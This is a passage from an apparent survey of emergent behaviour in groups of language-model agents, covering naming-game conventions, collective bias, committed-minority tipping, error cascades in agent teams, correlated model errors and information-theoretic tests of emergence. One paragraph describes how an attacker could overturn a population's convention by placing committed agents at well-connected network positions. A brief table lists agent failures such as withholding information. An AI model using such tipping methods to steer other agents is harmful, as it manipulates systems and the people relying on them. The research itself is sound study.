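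| Type | possibly IIb during the rise; IIa afterwards |

A diagram drawn in advance would have shown that each program responds to the others' prices, and so that collusion was possible, but not whether the programs would collude or compete. Even full details of the components might not have been enough to predict which would happen. Lee's 20 all-DeepSeek markets had the same model, instructions and connections, yet ten ended near competitive profits, five near monopoly profits and five in between.

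## Naming conventions among language-model agents

Agents in the naming game share the single goal of agreeing, and it does not matter what they agree on. This makes the effect of their interaction easier to see than in a market, where sellers' goals differ from one another's and from their customers'. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether groups of language-model agents playing the game would develop a convention, a shared but arbitrary habit such as greeting people with a handshake instead of a bow.

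### From one game to a shared name

The standard version had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ten letters that served as possible names. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One game goes as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, the ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five games, including its partners' choices and its points.
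3. Both choose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the game to their memories and forget the oldest one if they now hold more than five.

The instructions describe a game between two players and tell the agent to maximise its own points. They do not mention a larger group or a change of partner, and no agent sees how popular a letter is overall.

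Agents start with empty memories, so two agents choosing evenly among ten letters would match only one time in ten. With every model, the group came to agree on a single letter. Three of the four models did so by population round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. (In the team's later papers, a population round is as many games as there are agents.) Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in groups of 200, and when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

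The mechanism is easiest to follow with only two letters, Q and M. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched its partner, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. These habits alone would not produce agreement, because when a Q player meets an M player, both switch and the number of players using each letter stays the same.

Longer memories change this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that the choices of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fit a rule called fictitious play well. An agent that follows it chooses whatever its recent partners chose most often. Suppose all agents do this with a memory of five games, and let *x* be the share of agents who choose M. In a large group, after everyone has played about five more games, the share is roughly

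*x*(next) = 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five out of five random partners chose M. If 55% of agents choose M, the share grows to 59%, 67%, 80%, 94% and then almost 100%. If 5% choose M, the share falls to about 0.1%. A small lead that arises by chance is therefore enough to decide the outcome.

### A bias that a first move does not reveal

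If chance alone decided the outcome, Q and M would each win about half the time. The researchers compared the first choices of individual agents, whose memories were still empty, with the outcomes of 40 group runs per model.

| Model | Single agents that chose M first | Runs in which the group settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
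| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differed significantly from an even split, but the three Llama models settled on M nearly every time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this pattern collective bias. The order of the letters cannot explain it, because the program shuffled them for every agent in every game. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

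The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and failed, then played Q against M and failed again, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed in its memory, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often, but this one did so only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the likely memories, agents chose M 48.7% of the time in their second game and 56.3% in their third, so a test that stopped after the second game would have wrongly predicted that Q would win.

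Agents tested alone show no bias when their memories are empty, but they can show bias when they remember earlier games. The researchers found the source of this bias by questioning single agents about sample memories, without using a group. Covering every case is difficult because two letters and five remembered games allow 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on eleven pairs of words. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to run simulations. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models. Interaction could strengthen an agent's initial preference, reverse it, or create a preference where there was none. For the pair "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled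 on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

Group size also affected which convention emerged. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and groups reversed this preference only when they had at least six members. As groups grew, chance had less effect on the outcome, until the agents settled on the same word every time. This took two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. A trial with a few dozen agents may therefore settle on either of two conventions when a full-sized deployment would always settle on the same one.

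### How many dissenters it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group holds its convention by starting with complete agreement on one letter and adding agents that always chose the other. The critical mass is the smallest number of these committed agents that converts the whole group.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
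| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The Llama 3 figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the Llama 3 agents played in a larger group and remembered only three games. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a majority of two thirds of the agents opposed it. Earlier experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%.

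The formula for *x* helps explain why a threshold exists. If a share *c* of the agents always chooses the new letter and the rest follow their partners' majority, the new share is *c* plus (1 − *c*) times the formula's result. Use of the new letter stalls at about 20% when *c* is 15%, but spreads to everyone when *c* is above roughly 17%. This calculation treats both letters alike, so it cannot reproduce the gap between 10 agents and none for Llama 3.1, which reflects the same uneven responses to memory that cause the collective bias.

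The position of the committed agents can matter even more than their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities to simulate networks of 10,000 agents, each playing only with its neighbours. On a network where a few agents have many neighbours, the median critical mass was 3% when committed agents took the best-connected positions, 16% when they took random ones and 35% when they took the least connected. An attacker would only have to place committed agents where they meet many others, without breaking into any agent or sending false information.

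With more than two names, an attacker may also be able to move a group from one convention to another indirectly, which changes how difficult an attack is. Passaro and colleagues credit this point to *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of committed agents in groups that again use a single model.

### Whether the group acts back on its members

The agents in the espresso market all saw a price that reflected everyone's purchases. A naming-game agent sees no such group-wide signal and interacts with one partner at a time. By Fromm's criterion, this is peer-to-peer feedback, which would make the naming convention Type Ib. By Vega and Nowzari's formula, the convention is Type II because an agent's behaviour depends on the states of other agents.

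Random pairing makes Type II the better description. Five random partners amount to a small opinion poll, through which a letter's overall popularity influences each agent's next choice. The equation that Flint and colleagues use for very large groups shows this dependence. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

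d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

An agent's prospects depend on the shares *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ in the whole group, even though it never observes them. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, similarly describe agents with randomly drawn partners as responding to the state of the whole population. If agents always met the same few neighbours, their polls would cover only a small part of the group, and Type Ib would fit better.

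Whether the feedback is positive or negative depends on how close the group is to agreement. A small lead grows when the group is almost evenly split, as in Type IIb, but the same rule removes small deviations once nearly all agents agree, as in Type IIa. Darius and colleagues tentatively suggest Type IIIb, which would need a barrier and a shock. In the committed-minority experiments, the barrier could be the group's memories, which protect its convention, and the shock could be the arrival of enough dissenters to overturn it. But Fromm also expects new roles to appear, and in these experiments one letter only replaces another.

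Under this structure, an overseer could change the outcome only by changing the agents' memories, their model or the way the program pairs them. The agents have no lasting connections to cut and, unlike traders in the futures market, no common price feed to pause.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions arose spontaneously. They note that the simulation code contains a rule from the classic naming game, under which agents whose words match keep only that word. They consider it trivial that the agents then repeat it.

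Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data include the test material. Language models have probably read about coordination games, so the agents may simply be reproducing the known result. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked whether the rules resembled an existing theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting the overall outcome, though many managed it.

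*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the matching rule as a standard part of the game. It adds that the rule does not make group-wide agreement trivial, because different pairs can settle on different words and then have to give them up. The measured responses support this argument. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then failed to match a partner who chose M switched to M about 94% of the time, so one success did not stop it from changing letters.

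In a test for leakage from training data, the models were asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and they always answered one player. A model that followed its own advice to stick to its first successful letter would prevent the group from agreeing. A memorised outcome also cannot easily explain why a committed minority succeeds, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q unprompted, since the textbook advice is to keep a convention that works.

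The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour but less so about the origin of the agents' habits. Research on coordination games gives no reason to expect agents to settle on M rather than Q. But a tendency to copy partners may well come from training data, and asking a model whether it recognises a game cannot show whether it uses that knowledge while playing. The agreement still arises from the agents' interactions, so it is emergent wherever they got their habits. The critique does cast doubt on whether the result would carry over to real tasks that do not resemble a textbook game.

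Keeping the instructions identical and changing only which agents meet would separate the explanations. Agents that replay a known ending should reach the same result each time. Passaro and colleagues came close to this test with Llama 3.1 and the words "young" and "old", in groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. No run reached agreement with random partners, but every run did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every game, agreement disappeared again. Any knowledge of the game was already in the model's stored responses, which were the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

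This result does not establish where the responses came from. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about coordination games, then comparing how they respond to the same memories. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen, but consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed one possible clue by leaving out explicit rewards, and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still moved from a neutral start towards one name, though the agents might have recognised the task anyway.

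### Fixed neighbours and human partners

Networks can also change which convention wins. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents with random partners always settled on "she" over "he", but with four fixed neighbours each they chose "he" in 95% of runs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 simulations with 16 agents, each with three neighbours. Centralised networks, with tight clusters and long paths between them, retained more competing letters than decentralised ones. With longer memories, centralised groups settled faster, but into lasting disagreement, and decentralised groups settled more slowly.

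Robustness also depends on the network, but the direction of the effect differs between models. In groups of Phi agents, overturning the stronger word took a median of 29% committed agents when partners were random and 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24% and 31%. A test with random partners would therefore overstate the robustness of Phi groups with fixed neighbours and understate that of Llama 3.1 groups.

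Flint Ashery and colleagues left groups that mix different models to future research, and the later naming-game studies described here also use one model per group. Other researchers have mixed agents with people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked randomly paired participants to describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, and measured agreement by how similar the final descriptions were.

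| Share of AI agents | Strength of agreement compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 4% higher |

When agents made up 12.5% of participants, they seemed to adapt to the people, though only three agents took part in that condition. At 75%, the people moved towards the agents. Participants agreed well in both conditions, but they used words like "rabbit" and "sit" at 12.5% and words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" at 75%. At intermediate shares, neither side adapted fully. When Chen and colleagues replaced the agents' model with a smaller one in the 33.3% condition, agreement recovered to slightly above the level reached by people alone, so the share of agents does not determine the outcome by itself.

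*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of AI systems could form conventions, but mixed pairs consistently failed, even when the instructions made the AI's messages about as long as human ones. An assessor who had tested only pairs of the same kind would have expected the mixed pairs to succeed.

| | Naming game |
|---|---|
| Agents | language-model agents, sometimes including a committed minority; people in some later studies |
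| Components | one shared language model, instructions, private memories, the program that pairs agents and awards points |
| Interactions | direct, in pairs, without a central record |
| Feedback | positive while a name is gaining ground; negative once the group has agreed |
| Type | IIb while the convention forms, IIa afterwards; closer to Ib with fixed neighbours |

A diagram drawn beforehand would have shown that the group might settle on one name, but not which name or how many dissenters could overturn it. Detailed measurements of a single agent can supply much of this information, provided they cover the situations the agent will meet. Baumann and Starnini found the same when they studied how posts spread through networks of language-model agents. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time after seeing 2 of its 10 contacts share it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post,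 after seeing 20 of 100 contacts share it. Predictions based only on the fraction of contacts were inaccurate, while those that also used the number of contacts closely matched the full simulations.

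## The same models connected in different ways

Companies usually put language-model agents into teams to get work done, so the effect of a team's structure shows in how often the team gets the work right. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, studied when a team does better than one agent working alone. They gave agents the same tasks, tools and instructions under five arrangements, and repeated the comparison with different models.

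### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | one agent |
| Independent | nobody, and a final step combines the results | three agents |
| Centralised | a coordinator and each worker | three workers and a coordinator, for up to five rounds |
| Decentralised | every agent and every other agent | three agents, for three rounds of debate |
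| Hybrid | a coordinator and each worker, and some workers with one another | as for centralised, with extra exchanges between workers |

The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 configurations. Each arrangement had the same total budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Three agents that share this equally have 1,600 tokens each, and their messages count towards that limit.

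The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change when a team did the work. For example, +81% means that success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Research across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
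| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

Hybrid teams did about as well as centralised ones in financial analysis and office work, and lost 39% at crafting.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task can be divided into parts. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In Minecraft, each crafting step uses up materials, which changes what the next step can be. Agents that split such a task use much of their small budgets to tell one another what has changed.

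They also found that teams rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the four original sets of tasks, this effect is hard to separate from the first explanation, because the task that divides most easily was also one that single agents often failed. A 2026 revision added software repair and command-line work, bringing the total to 260 configurations, and the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 new combinations of model and task. It also held up best under stricter statistical tests. If the rule continues to hold, teams will help on fewer tasks as models improve, at least with a fixed budget.

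The revision weakened other claims. The original formula explained 51% of the variation in success on configurations held back from the fitting, and the revised one explains 37%. Kim and colleagues still report that it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-back configurations. But when they applied it to web research by three newer models, it predicted every time that the hybrid arrangement would be best, and it never was. The newer models also responded differently to the same arrangement. Compared with a single agent, an independent team did 22% worse with GPT-5.2 but 11% better with Gemini 3.0 Pro, although the two models score the same on the index of general ability that the formula uses.

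### How one error becomes several

Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step goes wrong 5% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. All ten steps go right with probability 0.95^10, or 60%, so the job fails 40% of the time. If a check after each step catches and corrects four errors in five, the error rate per step drops to 1%, and the job fails 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10% of the time. A longer job needs a better check, because with 50 steps the same check only reduces the failure rate from 92% to about 40%.

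This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In an error cascade, one mistake leads to others because an agent takes another agent's false statement as fact and builds on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked such a statement through several kinds of team and recorded the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In teams arranged in a chain, the share rose in steps as the statement reached one agent after another. Where agents received the statement from several others, the repeated exposure made them more likely to accept it.

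The paper's model also has a threshold above which a single error spreads rapidly. A simplified case shows why one should exist. Suppose each misled agent passes the error to three colleagues who have not yet heard it. If each colleague accepts it half the time, each misled agent misleads 1.5 others on average, and an error that starts with one agent misleads about eight more in the fifth round. If better checking reduces acceptance to 30%, each misled agent misleads only 0.9 others on average and the error eventually stops spreading, though in a large enough team it will still have misled about ten agents on average by then.

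Kim and colleagues report the best-known figures on this subject. Errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised ones, 5.1 times in hybrid ones and 4.4 times in centralised ones. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), an article for Google Research, presents the contrast between independent and centralised teams as evidence that a coordinator makes a team safer.

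On the original paper's averages, independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.2 rather than 17. The paper defined amplification as a team's failure probability divided by a single agent's, which could not exceed 1.9 here even if the teams always failed. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the same amplification figures beside a proof that is hard to reconcile with them. The proof shows that if a result fails whenever at least one of *n* independent agents errs, amplification cannot exceed *n*, which would be three here.

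The revised paper describes the four figures as measurements of the agents' working records and defines a separate measure for whole tasks. It also uses the same value for an arrangement across all kinds of task. In the original analysis, amplification did significantly more damage in tasks that required many tools, but this effect disappeared when the researchers added the two new sets of tasks.

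The same paper also reports a result that is easier to interpret. Teams in which members or a coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose members worked independently made 4.6% more. Checking therefore seems to help, but much less than one would expect from the famous figures.

### A shared model as a hidden link

A check is less useful if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker. Suppose the checker shares half of the worker's errors in the ten-step job, because both agents run on the same model, and catches four in five of the rest. Each step then fails 3% of the time instead of 1%, and the job fails 26% of the time instead of 10%.

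Votes have the same weakness. Let each agent be wrong about 20% of questions. If five agents err independently, at least three of them are wrong about 6% of the time:

10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

If all five are copies with the same fault, they are wrong on the same questions, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. In the middle row below, the agents are all wrong on 10% of questions and make the rest of their errors independently.

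| Errors | Wrong majority among 5 agents | Among 25 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 6% | 0.04% |
| Half shared | 11% | 10% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% |

Adding agents removes almost all independent errors but none of the shared ones. Like espresso programs that all run on one model, the copies are linked through the model they share, so a fault in a widely used model could affect many teams at once.

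In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models that are not copies of each other make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
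| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. But accurate models also tended to agree with each other, even when their companies and designs differed. A developer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

Some of this agreement could arise because certain wrong answers are tempting and would mislead people too. Whatever the cause, it affects a team that votes. Two correct agents out of five can win if the other three all give different wrong answers, but they lose if those three give the same one.

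Correlated errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer. The effect was stronger for models from the same company. A coordinator that reviews its workers' answers is in a similar position.

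They then simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Shared error cannot account for the whole difference, because weak applicants would do badly under any sensible ranking. But the simulation shows how much firms' decisions can coincide even when the firms never communicate.

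Mixing models might reduce the problem, but there is little evidence so far. In the revised version of their study, Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below a team made up only of the stronger model, while the decentralised teams scored 2 points above it. All but one of the mixed teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of including a weaker agent rather than the value of combining models that make different mistakes.

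More capable models may also be quicker to adopt one another's errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models remained more independent. It suggests that larger models argue more persuasively, so the others defer to them. If so, more capable models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder to correct.

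### How many failures lie between agents

A team of agents can fail for reasons unrelated to how they are connected. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine how seven popular frameworks for agent teams handled more than 200 tasks. They used the results to build MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that the current version draws on more than 1,600 records and that the frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of the time.

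*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of misalignment between agents as 36.9%, apparently from the earlier and smaller set of records. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives 32.3%. It presents the figure as a result for its own agents, but its numbers for two kinds of failure are identical to those that Meiklejohn reports for MAST, so the whole breakdown probably comes from there. The 32.3% consists of:

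| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent does not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| A conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores a colleague's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

The two largest items could happen to an agent working alone. The three that clearly concern an exchange with someone else (not asking, ignoring and withholding) add up to 9.5%. But missing or faulty verification makes up another 17.3%, and some of those cases must be errors that one agent made and the next failed to catch. "About a third" therefore fairly summarises how MAST groups its failures, but it is a poor estimate of how many arise from interaction. To estimate that, researchers would have to give the same tasks to single agents and see which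 failures disappeared.

The shares may also not apply to agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agent teams behind MAST shared a coordinator and a workspace. Agents that keep private records have no shared conversation history to lose, but they can fail in ways MAST does not list, such as never discovering that another agent has a skill they need.

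*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to link specific failures to how the agents were arranged. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When agents worked in sequence, the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident probability without checking it. The researchers consider it feasible to predict from a team's design which MAST failures it is most likely to show. Such predictions would be useful to an assessor, but the evidence is a few cases that the researchers matched to MAST afterwards, one of which fitted no single entry well.

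### What a coordinator adds

An error cascade is peer-to-peer feedback, as in Fromm's Type Ib. In a strict chain, each agent affects only those after it, so the cascade stops at the end of the chain. In a debate, a false claim can return to the agent that made it. If two other agents have adopted the claim by then, the first agent appears to have two independent confirmations, although all three rely on the same mistake.

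A coordinator adds top-down feedback when it assesses the whole team's progress and uses that assessment to direct the next round of work. If it only combines finished results at the end, as in the independent arrangement, the workers receive no feedback. The feedback is negative when the coordinator detects an error and sends the work back, and positive when it treats the error as correct and includes it in everyone's next instructions.

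The coordinators that Kim and colleagues tested seem to have corrected more errors than they spread. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, and contradicted themselves less often. Hybrid teams, which also let workers talk to one another, had coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

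The price is a single point of failure. If a coordinator misdirects the team in 5% of rounds, the chance of at least one bad round in five is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and hiring more workers does not reduce it. The coordinator can also run out of room. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses the limit as

*N* · *m* ≤ *W*,

where *N* is the number of workers, *m* the length of each report and *W* the amount of text the coordinator can take in at once. A hundred reports of 2,000 tokens need room for 200,000. Beyond the limit, further workers dilute the useful information.

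A weak coordinator may matter less than this suggests. In the teams that paired a strong model with a weak one, a weak coordinator with strong workers always did better than the reverse, for example 42% against 37% with two versions of Claude. But that was on one kind of task, and a weak model can coordinate well if the workers do most of the thinking.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tests agents that have no coordinator to assign them tasks. They post findings to a shared store and read only a limited amount from it. Performance on web research kept improving up to 128 agents, whereas Kim and colleagues tested at most nine and saw one model's results peak at seven. The paper attributes the poor returns in earlier studies to agents reading without limit. If so, the apparent limit on team size was partly a limit on how much each agent had to read.

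In the same system, seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that produced only error messages. But the broken agent posted nothing to the store, so it could not mislead the others. An agent that posted plausible falsehoods would be a harder test, since every other agent could read them.

| | Teams of language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Agents | workers and, in some teams, a coordinator |
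| Components | language models, often shared; instructions, tools, token budget, shared workspace or message store |
| Interactions | direct, through messages; indirect, through a shared workspace or store |
| Feedback | peer-to-peer in chains and debates; top-down where a coordinator directs further rounds |
| Type | Ib for an error cascade; II where a coordinator or shared store feeds the team's progress back to its members |

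A developer could have used a diagram to see where errors might spread, where to put a check and which agent the whole team depended on. The diagram could not have shown whether the team would beat a single agent, since the same centralised structure gained 81% on one task and lost 50% on another. Measuring the agents can provide some of the missing information. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) recorded how individual agents respond to errors in their input, combined this with the structure of the workflow, and predicted which teams would spread errors more strongly.

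## Testing whether a group behaviour is emergent

When a team of agents gives a wrong answer, its members may have led one another to it, or they may have been wrong from the start. The answer is emergent only in the first case, where it comes from the interaction. An observer's surprise cannot distinguish the two cases, since a well-informed observer might expect either. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that compare a group's behaviour with what its members do, or would do, without one another.

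### Subtracting the parts from the whole

One approach is to list everything the group does and remove whatever its members' separate behaviours could add up to. Whatever remains is emergent. Szabo, Teo and Chengleput (2014) describe this as the set difference between the macro and micro levels, and name work by Kubík in 2003 and by Szabo and Teo in 2012 as examples.

Suppose two delivery robots have to pass through the same doorway from opposite sides. Each robot always gets through when alone, so we would predict that both will get through. If they meet in the doorway and neither can move, the deadlock is emergent because it differs from the outcome we predicted from each robot's behaviour alone.

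Whether a group behaviour counts as emergent depends on which operations are allowed when "adding up" the agents' behaviours. Freund, Kelemen and Păun represent each agent's behaviour as a formal language, which is a set of permitted sequences of symbols. They allow only basic operations for combining languages, such as joining sequences end to end. If they allowed more operations, fewer behaviours would count as emergent. Teo, Luong and Szabo (2013) also use grammars, and aim to detect and measure emergence without knowing in advance what to look for. *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems* (Luong, 2014) applies this approach to a flock of birds.

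The lists soon become too long to compute. Ten robots that can each occupy 100 positions have 100^10, or 10^20, joint positions at a single moment. Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, criticise existing methods because they either are computationally infeasible or require detailed knowledge of the emergent behaviour beforehand.

Subtraction also misses emergent behaviour that agents could produce by chance without interacting. In the naming game, a single Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose the letter M about half the time. If 24 such agents chose independently, all of them would choose M about once in 17 million attempts. Subtraction would therefore remove this outcome, even though the real groups settled on M in every run. To catch such cases, a test has to compare how often the outcome occurs with and without interaction.

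### Information that only the parts together carry

Information theory uses frequencies to measure uncertainty. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. For example, learning the result of a fair coin toss reduces uncertainty by 1 bit.

Bar-Yam's three light switches, of which an even number must be on, make a good example. If someone sets the first two at random, the rule fixes the third:

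| First switch | Second switch | Third switch |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| off | on | on |
| on | off | on |
| on | on | off |

The third switch is on when exactly one of the other two is on, a relation known as exclusive-or. Whichever way the first switch is set, the third is equally likely to be on or off, so the first switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the third. The second alone also gives 0 bits, but the two together give 1 bit. Information that parts carry only together is called synergy.

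Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It splits what two parts reveal about a target into four amounts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

If all three switches always matched, either of the first two would reveal the third, and the bit would be redundant. If the third copied only the first, the bit would be unique to the first. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They add that losing one part can destroy synergy, while redundant information survives in the other parts.

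The split is rarely as clean as in these examples. The data yield three measurements (what each part reveals alone, and what both reveal together) for four unknown amounts, so the analyst has to add a rule. Suppose a safe opens only if two keys are both turned, and each key is turned independently half the time. Knowing the positions of both keys gives 0.81 bits of information about whether the safe is open, and knowing either one alone gives 0.31. One common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single amounts, which leaves nothing unique to either key and 0.50 bits of synergy. Another method measures how much one could reveal about the safe without revealing anything about either key by itself. The maximum is 0.31 bits, which comes from revealing only whether the keys are in the same position. Both methods find synergy, but the amounts are not comparable between studies that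 use different rules.

With six or more parts, the full calculation becomes intractable. Researchers then examine pairs or triples, or use a simpler score. Let *V* describe the whole group and *X*ₖ the state of agent *k*:

score = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next).

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate predictions added together. Suppose two agents choose heads or tails at random in every round, but always match if they matched in the previous round and differ if they differed. Whether they match now perfectly predicts whether they match in the next round, but neither agent's choice alone predicts this at all, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If ten identical agents instead alternate between guessing too high and too low, the group's present error perfectly predicts its next error, and so does each agent's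 guess, which makes the score 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because the score subtracts the same redundant bit once for each agent.

Interaction can produce group behaviour without synergy. Once a group has settled on a name, any agent's choice reveals everyone else's, so the information is redundant. The same is largely true of investors who all sell because the price is falling, and a test for synergy alone could miss this kind of herding. Synergy can also appear without interaction. If two strangers toss coins in separate rooms, the two results together reveal whether the coins match, but neither result does so alone. A high synergy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score for agents that ignore one another.

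### A guessing game with shared feedback

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. The agents do not know the group's size or each other's guesses. They all receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

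Agents that all use the same strategy do badly in this game. Suppose the target is 128 and all ten agents halve the remaining range each time. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15 and 13, for sums of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 130. No whole number lies between 12 and 13, so their sum can only alternate between 120 and 130. They could win if eight agents guessed 13 and two guessed 12, but no one can tell them which agents should guess which number.

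Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions:

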